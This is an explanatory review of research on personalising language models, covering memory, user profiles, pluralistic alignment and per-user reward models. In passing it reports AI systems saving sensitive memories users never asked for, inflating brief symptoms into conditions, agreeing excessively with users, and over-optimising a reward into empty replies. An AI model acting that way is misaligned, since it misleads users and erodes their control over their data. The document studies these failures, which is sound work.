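Gârbacea argues that language models should learn individual preferences rather than pooled ones, partly on the grounds that much disagreement between raters is legitimate. An expert wants precise terms and little background, a beginner wants analogies, and neither is mistaken. This is a convincing reason to vary how an answer is presented, but Gârbacea holds that factual accuracy should not vary between users.

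Gârbacea also claims that pooling always favours somebody, citing Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply to RLHF, but the 60/40 example supports the claim without it. Still, pooling sets only the default, and Marta can ask for three short tips. Gârbacea replies that users should not have to keep writing such instructions, and also counts stored text about the user as personalisation. So for preferences that people can put into words, the dispute is mostly about convenience.

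The argument also requires that tailoring help people in the minority without hurting anyone else. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) describe the ideal case, in which two equally large groups each value their own answer at 1 and the other group's at 0. Every shared policy has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that gives each group its own answer reaches 1. In practice, the system has to work out which group a user belongs to. In the 60/40 example, tailoring beats giving everyone A only if the system guesses right more than 60 per cent of the time, and some of its errors will affect people whom A would have suited. A later section covers how large the gain is with real users.

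Finally, the risks have to be manageable. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", where tone, length and format adapt to the user but safety rules stay the same for everybody. Gârbacea answers the objection that a detailed profile makes manipulation easier by arguing that pushing everyone towards the majority's preferences is also manipulation. That reply is weak because a shared default can impose a norm on people, but it does not use knowledge of one person's fears or habits to persuade them.

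### The argument for a shared model

Some answers, such as a tax deadline, should be the same for everyone, and people in PRISM asked for truthfulness more often than any other quality. A shared model is also easier to check. If an auditor finds that it gives bad medical advice, the finding applies to all its users, whereas a tailored assistant might give that advice only to people with a certain profile. Gârbacea accepts that common standards matter and argues that personalisation within limits can preserve them.

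People also share many tastes. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, the middle position was the most common, and Kirk and colleagues' trial showed that pooled ratings can improve an assistant for a very diverse group. Gârbacea responds that satisfied users have nothing to compare their assistant with, and that high average satisfaction can hide people the assistant serves badly. Both points are fair and give reason to measure the gain from tailoring, but they don't show that the gain is large.

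The small amount of data from each user is a bigger obstacle. The median participant made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. Suppose someone picks the longer reply in 12 of 19 comparisons. The 95 per cent confidence interval for how often they would do so in the long run is about 41 to 81 per cent, so they may not prefer longer replies. With 42 out of 67, the interval narrows to about 51 to 73 per cent, which is only just enough to show a preference on a single trait. A system can do better by also using data from similar users, but then it is partly pooling again. It can also ask users directly, which works for preferences they can describe.

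The last worry is that each user will hear only their own view. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with the range of claims that people make when they discuss a question. The models covered fewer of these claims once the user had revealed a belief. A stored profile could reveal the user's beliefs in every conversation, including ones where the user would have preferred to hear the other side. Gârbacea takes this risk seriously but notes that a single model for everyone can also narrow debate. In an experiment that Gârbacea cites, heavy use of a language model led to nearly 70 per cent more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

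### Options in between

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) sets out three other ways for a model to handle disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

A model could present every reasonable view, in this case a broad expansion, an expansion with exemptions and no change. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable. Current models do this poorly. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 60 questions with 1,208 Americans. The models' average scores for covering people's views ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 is full coverage. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains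 models to cover more views, applies the benchmark by sorting participants into groups by opinion. A group counts as covered if a judge model predicts that its members would rate the reply above 4 out of 5 on average for representing their views.

Bland answers do not achieve this. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models which covered more views tended to be somewhat less politically neutral. A model can also cover too many views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* warns of false balance if developers define the range of reasonable views badly. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking how many of people's views a reply includes and what share of the views in the reply are held by real people.

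A model's answers can also mirror a population. If half the residents want a broad expansion, 30 per cent want exemptions and 20 per cent want no change, the model gives these answers in the same proportions. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) does this by generating answers from the standpoint of different demographic groups and combining them. It tests the result against national surveys on 28,763 country-question pairs. Such a model could help somebody learn what a population thinks, but it makes a poor assistant because each user gets an answer drawn at random.

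Matching the overall proportions can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one with 80 per cent in favour of a proposal and the other with 20 per cent. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still gets the overall proportion exactly right. Coverage can also be superficial. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), the reviews Gemini 2.5 wrote using a variety of personas covered 98 per cent of the topics in people's own reviews, but all the models covered far fewer of the perspectives people took on those topics.

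A company could also tailor answers to groups instead of individuals, which eases the shortage of data. Brodkey and colleagues designed a method for overlapping groups that needs only one comparison from each person. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For the worst-served group, the method had a distortion of 1.08 (lower is better), compared with 1.28 for Nash learning applied to everyone at once. Serving coffees at random gave 1.12, so the best shared policy was worse for that group than no training. The researchers simulated the comparisons from the ratings and chose the groups partly by looking at some of the data. When group membership is unrelated to what people like, their method can guarantee no more than a shared policy can.

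The third option is steerability, where a model takes on a perspective or priority when someone asks for it. A user could tell it to put access for people with limited mobility first when discussing the streets. This is the closest of the three to what ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer through custom instructions, and it leaves the choice with the user. Its weakness is that a label can trigger a stereotype. If Owen mentions that he is 58, the assistant may assume he is unfamiliar with video calls and start explaining them. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend comparing a steered model's answers with what members of the group actually say, and checking that its answers hardly change on questions where groups agree.

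## Personalising through profiles and memory

An assistant with notes on Owen himself has less need to guess from his age whether he can manage a video call. If his earlier chats show that he runs one every week, the system can store that fact and leave out the explanation. To personalise through context in this way, a system usually extracts facts about the user from past chats, stores them, selects the ones relevant to a new request and uses them in the response.

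### From old chats to a new answer

Suppose Marta has used an assistant for several months. A language model goes through her settings and chats and lists what they reveal about her:

| Entry | Evidence | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers short answers | Marta wrote this in her settings | She may want more detail on some subjects |
| Manages a warehouse | She mentioned it while working on her CV | It will be wrong if she changes jobs |
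| Has an interview on Thursday | She said so in a chat | It is out of date by Friday |
| Is learning French | She once asked for a French translation of an email to a holiday landlord | It is probably false |

The system then stores these entries as a list, a set of files or a running summary. It also has to merge duplicates and keep the entries current. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July should later become a note that they went there in July.

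Two weeks later, Marta asks for a podcast for her drive to work, and the system has to select the relevant entries. *VIBE-Bench*, a test published in September 2026, distinguishes a user's profile, which is the same for every request, from the preference that should guide the answer, which depends on the request. It therefore treats the profile only as evidence about what the user wants now. A simple system looks for entries that resemble the request in wording or meaning, and a more elaborate one uses a language model to choose them. Either could pick "is learning French", because many people practise languages with podcasts.

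Finally, the system puts the selected entries into the model's context, with instructions on how to use them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives two versions of these instructions. The ordinary version is to use memories where they are relevant and not to force in unrelated ones. The aggressive version is always to look for a connection and to mention the memories explicitly. With either version, Marta may get a list of podcasts for learners of French.

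She can at least see the mistake if the answer begins "Since you're learning French", but if it only lists French podcasts, she may have no idea why. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses the term "epistemic overreach" for an answer built on an assumption about the user that the model does not flag.

### What users write and what systems infer

Marta knows about her stated preference for short answers because she wrote it, but she may never have seen the French entry, which is an inference. Inferences are useful because few people would write down everything that could improve an answer. In OpenAI's example, someone who mentions living near San Francisco should then get local suggestions without asking for them.

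ChatGPT users seem to have asked for very few of their saved memories. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 participants who had requested a copy of their ChatGPT data and donated it. The other 15 had no entries. The researchers searched the message that triggered each entry for requests containing words such as "remember" or "save", and found none in 96 per cent of cases. ChatGPT evidently saved many facts on much weaker cues than the explicit requests that OpenAI describes. Some of these users may have been happy with that, since people who leave memory on may want the assistant to take its own notes.

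According to Dash and colleagues, 28 per cent of the entries contained personal data as European law defines it, most often names and details of people's economic, social or cultural identity. Seven per cent contained data in the law's specially protected categories, mainly health data. OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive information unless the user asked. The researchers also found psychological insights in 52 per cent of entries. Most of these concerned wishes and goals, but one recorded a user's fear of failure in career decisions. The entries were labelled with GPT-4o, whose labels matched those of human annotators 74 per cent of the time for personal data and 93 per cent for psychological content, so the 28 per cent figure is less reliable than the 52 per cent figure.

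The study also reports that 84 per cent of memories were grounded in what users had said, but the test was lenient. The figure is the average share of an entry's words that also occurred somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. One person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". The word "Nirvana" appears in both, but the person didn't say in the request that they liked the band.

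A stricter test is whether the entry follows from the user's words. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed 77 per cent of the entries as things users had said directly or in other words, 14 per cent as logical inferences, and 9 per cent as having weak support or none. Some of the last group may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o could not see.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found a similar lack of requests in a larger sample from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Of 7,051 entries from 766 users, 95 per cent were saved without a recognisable command. The paper also describes ChatGPT turning questions about passing symptoms into notes about ongoing conditions, such as a persistent dry cough. This is a more serious version of Marta's French entry, because the assistant could bring up an illness long after the person has recovered. The paper gives examples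 of this problem but does not measure how often it happens.

Both studies cover ChatGPT's older saved memories, so they do not show how accurate the summaries from the newer background process are. Users can read and correct these summaries and tell ChatGPT which subjects to bring up and when. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, users can also see which information ChatGPT used to personalise an answer, and edit or delete it. Marta could use this to trace the podcasts back to the French entry. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) suggests also showing users' own statements separately from the system's interpretations. Marta could then check the interpretations first.

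### How people judge each step

Most tests of personalisation use invented users and have a language model judge the answers. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) instead took 550 conversations by 50 real users from a public collection and paid people to judge extraction, selection and the final answers separately.

A Llama model first listed lasting facts about each user, which the paper calls attributes. Three annotators then marked each attribute as accepted, rejected or uncertain. The share marked rejected or uncertain was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. A system that looks accurate on synthetic conversations may therefore do much worse on real ones.

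The researchers then used GPT-5.4 to sort 1,225 uncertain cases by cause. In 53.9 per cent, the model had overgeneralised, for example by inferring from one translation request that a user "is learning French". In 20.3 per cent, the conversation excerpt contained no evidence for the attribute. In 16.1 per cent, the model had treated the content of a task as a fact about the user. After one request involving a fictional cover letter, it recorded that the user had five years of marketing experience.

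Many of these errors can be repaired. Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the annotators' labels to check each attribute against the conversation. It caught 93 per cent of the problematic attributes, though about four in ten of the attributes it flagged were fine. The extraction model then revised or removed the flagged attributes. In a trial with 250 attributes, this raised the share that people accepted from 58 per cent to above 90 per cent. An accepted entry is supported by the conversation but may not be useful. Marta's entry might become "has asked for a French translation", which is true but of little use for recommending podcasts.

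For the second step, the researchers paired attributes with 41 requests from another dataset and had annotators and models judge whether each attribute should affect the answer. The annotators selected about 20 per cent of attributes, while the models selected 40 to 60 per cent. The models' choices also matched one another more closely than the annotators' did, so adding more models as judges would not have revealed this over-selection.

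Suppose people consider 18 out of 100 user attributes relevant to a request, about the share in the study. At the rates the researchers measured, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would select 15 of the 18 and 25 irrelevant ones. A much smaller model they trained on the human judgements would select 12 relevant attributes and only 8 irrelevant ones. Before training, the smaller model had marked "the user is creative" as relevant to a simple factual question. Searching for attributes that resembled the request did worse than asking any of the large models, because an attribute can matter without resembling the request. For example, Owen's fifteen years without an interview should affect advice about what to wear, although the two have few words in common.

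In the last step, five models each wrote a generic answer and a personalised one. The personalised answers used only attributes that most annotators had judged relevant, so poor selection of attributes cannot explain the results. Annotators rated the personalised answer equal to or worse than the generic one in 54.6 per cent of cases. On average, personalisation slightly improved answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made those from two open models worse.

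The annotators gave almost the same ratings to answers with and without explicit mentions of the user's attributes, such as "Given your interest in machine learning". Several open models used as judges gave higher ratings to answers with explicit mentions, and every model judge rated personalised answers more highly than people did. The best judge's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.37 with people's. Researchers who rely on such judges may therefore reward a model for mentioning the user's attributes.

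The 54.6 per cent figure reflects annotators' judgements on behalf of strangers who had not made the requests, so it does not show how often the users themselves would have seen no benefit. An annotator might find a reference to warehouse work pointless when Marta would value it, or thoughtful when she would dislike it.

### Giving the model less of the profile

If models tend to use too much of the information they are given, one remedy is to give them less. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, start with a general profile of the user and shorten it for each kind of task. A language model writes instructions for shortening it, such as which kinds of evidence to keep. The system tests these instructions on about 20 examples and scores the results, and the model then revises the instructions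 based on the failures. After five rounds, the system keeps the version that did best on separate examples. No model's weights change, and a person can read the instructions.

Across 13 tasks and three models, the shortened profiles kept only 22.8 per cent of the original text and raised scores by 3.82 points on average, with gains in 33 of the 39 task-model combinations. In a check on one dataset, the original profiles supported 97.5 per cent of the claims in the shortened ones. However, the shortened profiles retained only 83.3 per cent of the evidence known to be relevant.

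The scores came from automatic measures, such as picking the right option out of four or predicting a product rating, and no users judged the answers. For the main test, the researchers created each user by combining the histories of two people from different datasets. Much of such a profile is irrelevant to the task, so trimming it may help more than trimming one person's history would.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, select values instead of facts. People fill in a questionnaire that measures how much they care about each of 19 values, such as achievement, security and tradition, relative to their own average. When someone asks for advice, a language model rates each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then calculates

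s_v = u_v · r_v

where *u_v* is the value's importance to the user and *r_v* its relevance. The two values with the highest scores go into the prompt. Suppose Marta asks whether to take a better-paid job in another city:

| Value | Importance to Marta | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Security | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Caring for people close to her | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
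| Tradition | −0.9 | 0.5 | −0.45 |

The prompt would instruct the model to prioritise achievement and security. It would also include that tradition matters little to her, because the method lists up to two relevant values that the user ranks below average.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured how closely the order of values expressed in an answer matched the user's own order. With a Llama model, the correlation was 0.131 without any profile, 0.292 with the full profile and 0.372 with the selected values. The pattern was the same with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The match got worse when the researchers left out the values that users cared little about, so selection does not account for the whole gain.

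The main weakness is again the evaluation. Language models wrote the scenarios and also rated which values the answers expressed. When 51 people rated some of the answers, they saw the selected values only 0.19 points more strongly than in unpersonalised answers, on a scale from 1 to 6. They did not rate whether they would have wanted the advice, and Marta, for example, may want to hear about the value she tends to neglect.

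Other methods from September 2026 shorten the input differently. *Less Is Personal* (2026) trains a program to add records of the user's past behaviour one at a time and stop when more would not help. The method tests whether a record contains something specific to the user by swapping in a similar record from somebody else. *MemFold* (2026) compresses the relevant text into a fixed number of learned vectors. This saves context space, but Marta could not edit the vectors to remove the part about French.

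### Over-personalisation

Over-personalisation means using information about the user where it does not belong, or more than the situation calls for, even if the information is accurate. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's interest in cosmetic surgery.

A style that suits a private chat may be wrong in a message to a bank. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave models ten user profiles with preferences such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname, and asked for messages to recipients such as a tax official or a loan officer. One of the resulting messages, to an insurance agent, began "It's Rambo here!" Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each message. Gemini 3 Pro applied 86 per cent of the unsuitable preferences, and GPT-5.2 applied 41 per cent.

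Both models also applied nearly 90 per cent of the suitable preferences, so Gemini 3 Pro was hardly distinguishing between suitable and unsuitable ones. Adding one instruction to the prompt, to use only appropriate preferences, cut errors sharply, to 13 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 per cent for GPT-5.2, while reducing the use of suitable preferences by less than four percentage points. Both models have since been superseded, and the benchmark uses deliberately extreme cases, so its error rates probably overstate what people encounter in everyday use.

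*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of failures, with 1,700 items based on 20 users. It checks for irrelevant personal details, near-identical answers to different questions, and excessive agreement with the user (covered in a later section). Adding memory lowered models' scores by 26.2 to 61.1 per cent. Part of this drop was inevitable, since a model without memory has no personal details to misuse.

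With GPT-4o-mini, simple retrieval scored 56 out of 100 on this benchmark, while a more elaborate memory system called MemOS scored 42. But MemOS answered 78 per cent of questions about past conversations correctly, compared with 49 per cent for simple retrieval. A developer who chose on recall alone would therefore have picked MemOS, even though it overused memory more. Hu and colleagues found that memory systems retrieved entries even when none were relevant. The models then gave each word of memory more than twice as much attention (an internal weighting of the input) as each word of the question. This pattern may not hold for all models, since Jiang and colleagues found that memory modules could have opposite effects on over-personalisation in different models.

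Models can apply a preference even when they recognise that it is unsuitable. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, first asked models only whether each preference applied. On the *BenchPreS* cases, Gemma 4, an open model from Google, correctly excluded 99 per cent of the unsuitable preferences. But when it had to write the message, its answers scored 9.4 out of 10 for how strongly they reflected those same preferences.

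The researchers then asked models to decide on each preference and afterwards write the answer. Merely adding the writing task to the prompt made the models more inclined to apply a preference. They measured this inclination just before the model gave its decision:

s = log P(apply) − log P(suppress)

The model applies the preference if *s* is above zero. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to using emojis in a loan application and 0.4 to leaving them out, so that *s* is about 0.4. If the writing task typically adds 1 to the score, subtracting 1 gives −0.6 and the model leaves the emojis out. Jang and colleagues estimated this shift on separate examples and subtracted it. The models then applied unsuitable preferences less often and still followed most of the suitable ones. The correction works because the models already scored suitable preferences above unsuitable ones, and the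 only problem was that the scores were too high overall.

A fixed correction is less helpful when only the user knows what is appropriate. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), people who used AI companions objected when a companion brought up experiences they considered resolved, or used personal information in an unrelated task. They were also frustrated when it failed to use something they had already told it. One wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, and another wanted to be able to mark entries as outdated or wrong. If Marta doesn't get the job, the assistant cannot tell from the entry about her interview whether she would want to be asked about it.

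## Personalising through learned parameters

Marta could easily correct a note about her interview, but some preferences are hard to write down. She may like certain answers without being able to say what they have in common. With personalisation through parameters, a system learns such preferences from her choices and stores them as numbers. It can place the numbers ahead of her prompt, use them to rank possible replies, or put them in a small adapter that changes how the model processes text.

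### A user embedding before the prompt

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a vector, which has 4,096 numbers in an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents Personalised DPO, a method that puts extra vectors, typically ten, ahead of the prompt. Together these vectors form a user embedding and don't correspond to any words. Training sets their values along with the model's shared weights.

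For each comparison by a user *u*, the method calculates the same margin as ordinary DPO, but with the user's embedding in the input:

m_u = β · [ log π(y_w | x, u)/π_ref(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x, u)/π_ref(y_l | x) ]

It then repeats the calculation with a generic embedding that belongs to nobody in particular, which gives m_0, and combines the two:

loss = −α log σ(m_u) − (1 − α) log σ(m_0)

The weight of the user-specific term is α, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose Marta picks the three tips over the walk-through, and the margin is 1 with her embedding and −1 with the generic one. If α is 0.5, the loss is 0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 1.31, or 0.81. Training on her choice pushes both margins up, but most other users pick the walk-through, which pushes the generic embedding the other way. Marta's embedding is the generic one plus an offset that only her own choices change, so it can still favour the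 tips.

A new user gets the generic embedding, so the assistant behaves much like one trained with ordinary DPO. If the user has written something about themselves, the model can also take that text as input.

Ten vectors of 4,096 numbers are a lot to learn from a few choices, so Li and colleagues also tried building every embedding from a shared set of 10 or 100 components. Each user then needs only one weight per component. Kirk and colleagues used this version in their trial with real people, where it did only marginally better than pooled training, as the next section describes.

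In a simulation, Li and colleagues set seven annotators to always prefer the longer of two summaries and three to always prefer the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. The researchers count this as a success, because an empty reply is the best one for someone who always prefers the shorter. It is also reward over-optimisation for an individual, since a real person who likes short summaries still wants a summary.

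On PRISM, the method beat ordinary DPO in 62 to 66 per cent of comparisons, even though both models had the same text about each user. The test covered only 76 users, GPT-4o both simulated them and judged the comparisons, and a tie counted as a win for both models. Sampling error alone is about 11 percentage points either way.

### A reward made of shared components

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, leave the assistant's weights alone and personalise the reward. Each user's reward is a weighted sum of components that all users share:

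r_u(x, y) = λ_1 φ_1(x, y) + λ_2 φ_2(x, y) + …

Each φ scores a reply on one component, and each λ is the weight the user gives that component. For example, if the components are brevity and warmth, Marta's weights might be 1.0 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth, and Owen's might be 0.2 and 1.5.

| | Brevity | Warmth | Marta's reward | Owen's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tips | 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
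| Walk-through | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, Marta would pick the tips 86 per cent of the time and Owen would pick the walk-through 75 per cent. The program can draw several replies from the ordinary model and show each user the one with the highest personal reward. It can also use the reward to guide each reply as the model writes it.

The system learns the components from people's choices, so nobody has to specify them in advance. It starts from a table of these choices, with a row for each person and a column for each pair of replies, and looks for a small set of scores and weights that reproduces them. A neural network then learns to calculate the component scores for new replies. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label each component by comparing the replies at its two ends, which produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". These labels are only approximate,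 because different sets of components can produce exactly the same rewards.

The table requires several people to judge the same pair of responses, which few public datasets provide. PRISM has almost no such overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues filled the gaps with judgements from language models simulating the participants.

Now suppose a new user, Ines, arrives. The components are already fixed, so the system has only two numbers to estimate. It looks for the weights that minimise

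Σ −log σ(λ · d) + ½(λ_brevity² + λ_warmth²)

where *d* is how much more brevity and warmth the chosen reply has than the rejected one. The sum is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other term keeps the weights close to zero while there is little evidence, because a single choice would otherwise push them to infinity. After each of three comparisons, the estimates are:

| Comparison | Ines picks | Brevity weight | Warmth weight | Predicted chance of picking the tips |
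|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tips or walk-through | The tips | 0.47 | −0.24 | 76% |
| Equally short, one warmer by 2 | The warmer reply | 0.60 | 0.36 | 70% |
| One shorter by 1, the other warmer by 2 | The warmer reply | 0.51 | 0.65 | 59% |

After one choice, the system infers that Ines dislikes warmth, because the tips she chose were both shorter and colder. Her next choice corrects this. By the end, the system predicts that she has almost no preference between the tips and the walk-through, even though she picked the tips when asked.

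### How many comparisons a new user must give

Shenfeld and colleagues put the number at 10 to 20. They tested this with 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of replies. The system learned each person's weights from the first 15 comparisons. In the other 15, volunteers chose between GPT-4o's ordinary answer and a version adapted to them, and preferred the adapted one 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77).

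This is encouraging, especially because the components came from simulated users with invented traits. But the study did not test a version adapted to the volunteers' average taste. If most of them liked shorter answers, for example, making the same change for everyone could have produced part of the gain.

The number is small because the system has already learned from other people's choices what brevity and warmth look like, so it only has to estimate how much Ines cares about each. In simulations, training a separate reward model for each person took about 25 times as many answers to reach the same accuracy. With more components, the system can describe people in more detail but has more weights to estimate. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six components.

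A few comparisons are enough only if Ines's taste is a mixture of the components. If she mainly wants jokes and no component measures humour, more comparisons will not reveal that preference, and the system may attribute her choices to warmth.

### Why the other users have to differ

The existing users' preferences must also differ in ways that let the system separate the components. If a million people all care twice as much about brevity as about warmth, their data reveal only that one mixture, and the system cannot learn to separate the two. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, May 2026), a theory paper, makes this condition precise. Taken together, users' weights must cover every direction in the space of components along which an error could change somebody's best answer, but they can leave out directions that never affect a best answer.

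Kang measures success by regret, the total value users lose when the system's top-ranked answer is not the best one for them. If the condition holds, a simple learner that refits its model to all past choices and favours the replies that currently score highest keeps its regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If the condition fails, every learner in a broad class has a worst case in which regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. Logarithmic growth is slow, since going from a thousand interactions to a million only doubles the logarithm, so a lack of diversity makes learning less efficient but not hopeless.

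Kang proves that, for data collected in advance, the number of comparisons needed to reach an expected loss of ε grows only as log(1/ε), so cutting the loss from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about as many extra comparisons as cutting it from 0.01 to 0.001. The abstract also links this result to diversity, but diversity is not among the theorem's listed conditions.

All of this assumes that rewards are weighted sums of shared components, and that each user's best answer beats the next best by a clear margin. The theorems also cover only a fixed group of users and do not establish how many questions Ines must answer. They suggest that recruiting raters with unusual tastes can help more than recruiting many who resemble the existing ones.

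### Asking better questions

A system can also learn more from each answer by choosing its questions. After each choice the user makes, Shenfeld and colleagues' method asks about a pair of responses for which its prediction could be furthest off, given the weights still plausible for that user. In simulation, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

A system can rate a pair as uncertain even when the user's earlier choices settle it. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to avoid asking about such pairs. Automatic checkers score replies on several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and the method treats each past choice as a trade the user has accepted. In the example, Ines accepted one point less warmth for two points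 more brevity, and later showed that she likes warmth. Losing one point of warmth for three points of brevity is a better trade for her, so there is no need to ask about it. Her first two choices do not settle whether she would give up two points of warmth for one of brevity, so the third question in the table is worth asking.

The method discards replies that are clearly worse according to the user's past trade-offs, then picks two for which those trade-offs give conflicting rankings. Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the share of questions wasted on clearly worse replies shrinks towards zero. They also report that the method beats its competitors with the same number of questions. It needs qualities that a program can score with little computation, so it suits coding better than judging the tone of a condolence letter.

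### Allowing for uncertainty

Even well-chosen questions leave the system unsure about a new user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each person as a range of possible tastes instead of a single set of weights. The range is wide for somebody who has made few choices or shown varied tastes. The method compares this range with the ranges for several common styles learned from all users, and gives the most weight to the nearest styles.

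It also makes less confident predictions when the components disagree:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( μ / √(1 + 3.14 · s²/8) )

Here μ is the weighted average of A's lead over B on the components, and s² is the variance of those leads. Suppose two components have equal weight, and A leads by 3 on one and trails by 1 on the other. The average lead is 1 and the variance is 4. An ordinary model would give A a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and this one gives it 65 per cent.

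The method correctly predicted 61.8 per cent of choices in PRISM's human ratings, compared with 60.1 per cent for a single pooled reward model and 60.0 per cent for LoRe, an earlier factorisation method. The new method's probabilities were also more reliable, as the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7. Its advantage over the best competing personalised method was largest, at 1.9 points, for users who had made only one comparison.

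With artificial users whose tastes differed sharply, the gain was larger, from 90.4 to 95.3 per cent. In the same test, Shenfeld and colleagues' method scored 94.4 per cent for people in its training data but only 81.1 per cent for new users, well below the pooled model. A method that needs few comparisons in one simulation can therefore fail in another. The gain of less than two points on PRISM is probably a better guide to what current methods add for real people.

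### An adapter for each user

Adapters allow the largest changes because they alter how the model processes text at many points. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs. One trains a separate adapter of about 4.2 million parameters for each user. PER-PCS assembles adapters from pieces that users share. In Profile-to-PEFT, a second network generates the adapter from a text profile, so the system can serve a new user without further training.

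Cao and colleagues propose a method closer to a user embedding. Each person gets eight learned vectors, or about 32,800 numbers. A shared network adds information from the person's history, giving more weight to recent and relevant items, and a shared adapter helps the model use the vectors. In a test that involved predicting which tag a user would give a film, this design was right 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 67.9 per cent for separate adapters, 64.5 per cent for generated adapters and 59.8 per cent for the best text-based method.

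The design performed best on all six tasks in the study, but these tasks test whether a system can reproduce what a user wrote or chose, such as a headline or a product rating. That may not be what the user wants from an assistant. For example, someone who writes clumsy headlines may want an assistant that writes better ones.

Cao and colleagues emphasise that their design stores about 130 times fewer trained parameters per user than separate adapters, but it also keeps a vector for each item in the user's history. For a person with 1,000 items, these take up 8.2 megabytes, about as much as the adapter they help to replace. A company could prune or compress the vectors, but Cao and colleagues have not tested this in the paper.

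Training an adapter takes data that many users never provide. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, note that comparisons are rare for open-ended writing. Their method generates candidate replies, scores them with an outside measure of how well they suit the user, and trains on the pairs most likely to raise that score. Because the score replaces missing human choices, the method is limited by how accurately the score reflects the user's preferences.

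### Can a reward model judge for one person?

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tests whether reward models can identify which reply a particular person would want. Each question comes from a person whose earlier questions are on record, and is paired with a list of points that person wanted the answer to address. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply that covered these points and one that avoided them. In one example, one reply encourages the user to have a constructive conversation with their supervisor, while the other discusses technical matters.

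The benchmark has 2,830 such pairs. For meeting the person's needs, human annotators gave the replies that covered the points about 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected replies about 1.5. Ma and colleagues describe both sets of replies as equal in general quality, but the annotators also rated the rejected replies somewhat lower for helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 to 5.0.

| Judge | Accuracy across three subject areas |
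|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, without information about the user | 72–76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without information about the user | 67–74% |
| GPT-5.1, without information about the user | 65–71% |
| Personalised reward models, 8 billion weights | 49–68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the person's list of points | 98–99% |

General models do fairly well without knowing the user because many personal wishes, such as getting practical advice, are widely shared. Differences in style may also help, since a simple classifier that saw only how often each reply used words like "the" and "of" reached 61 to 65 per cent.

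The last row is the oracle, a judge given the list that Gemini had used to write the replies, which a real system would not have. Its near-perfect score is therefore expected, but the gap of more than 20 percentage points suggests that the main difficulty is working out what a person wants, not applying the criteria once they are known. Adding the person's raw history to a general reward model's input made it less accurate. When another model first turned the history into a list of likely points, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original figure.

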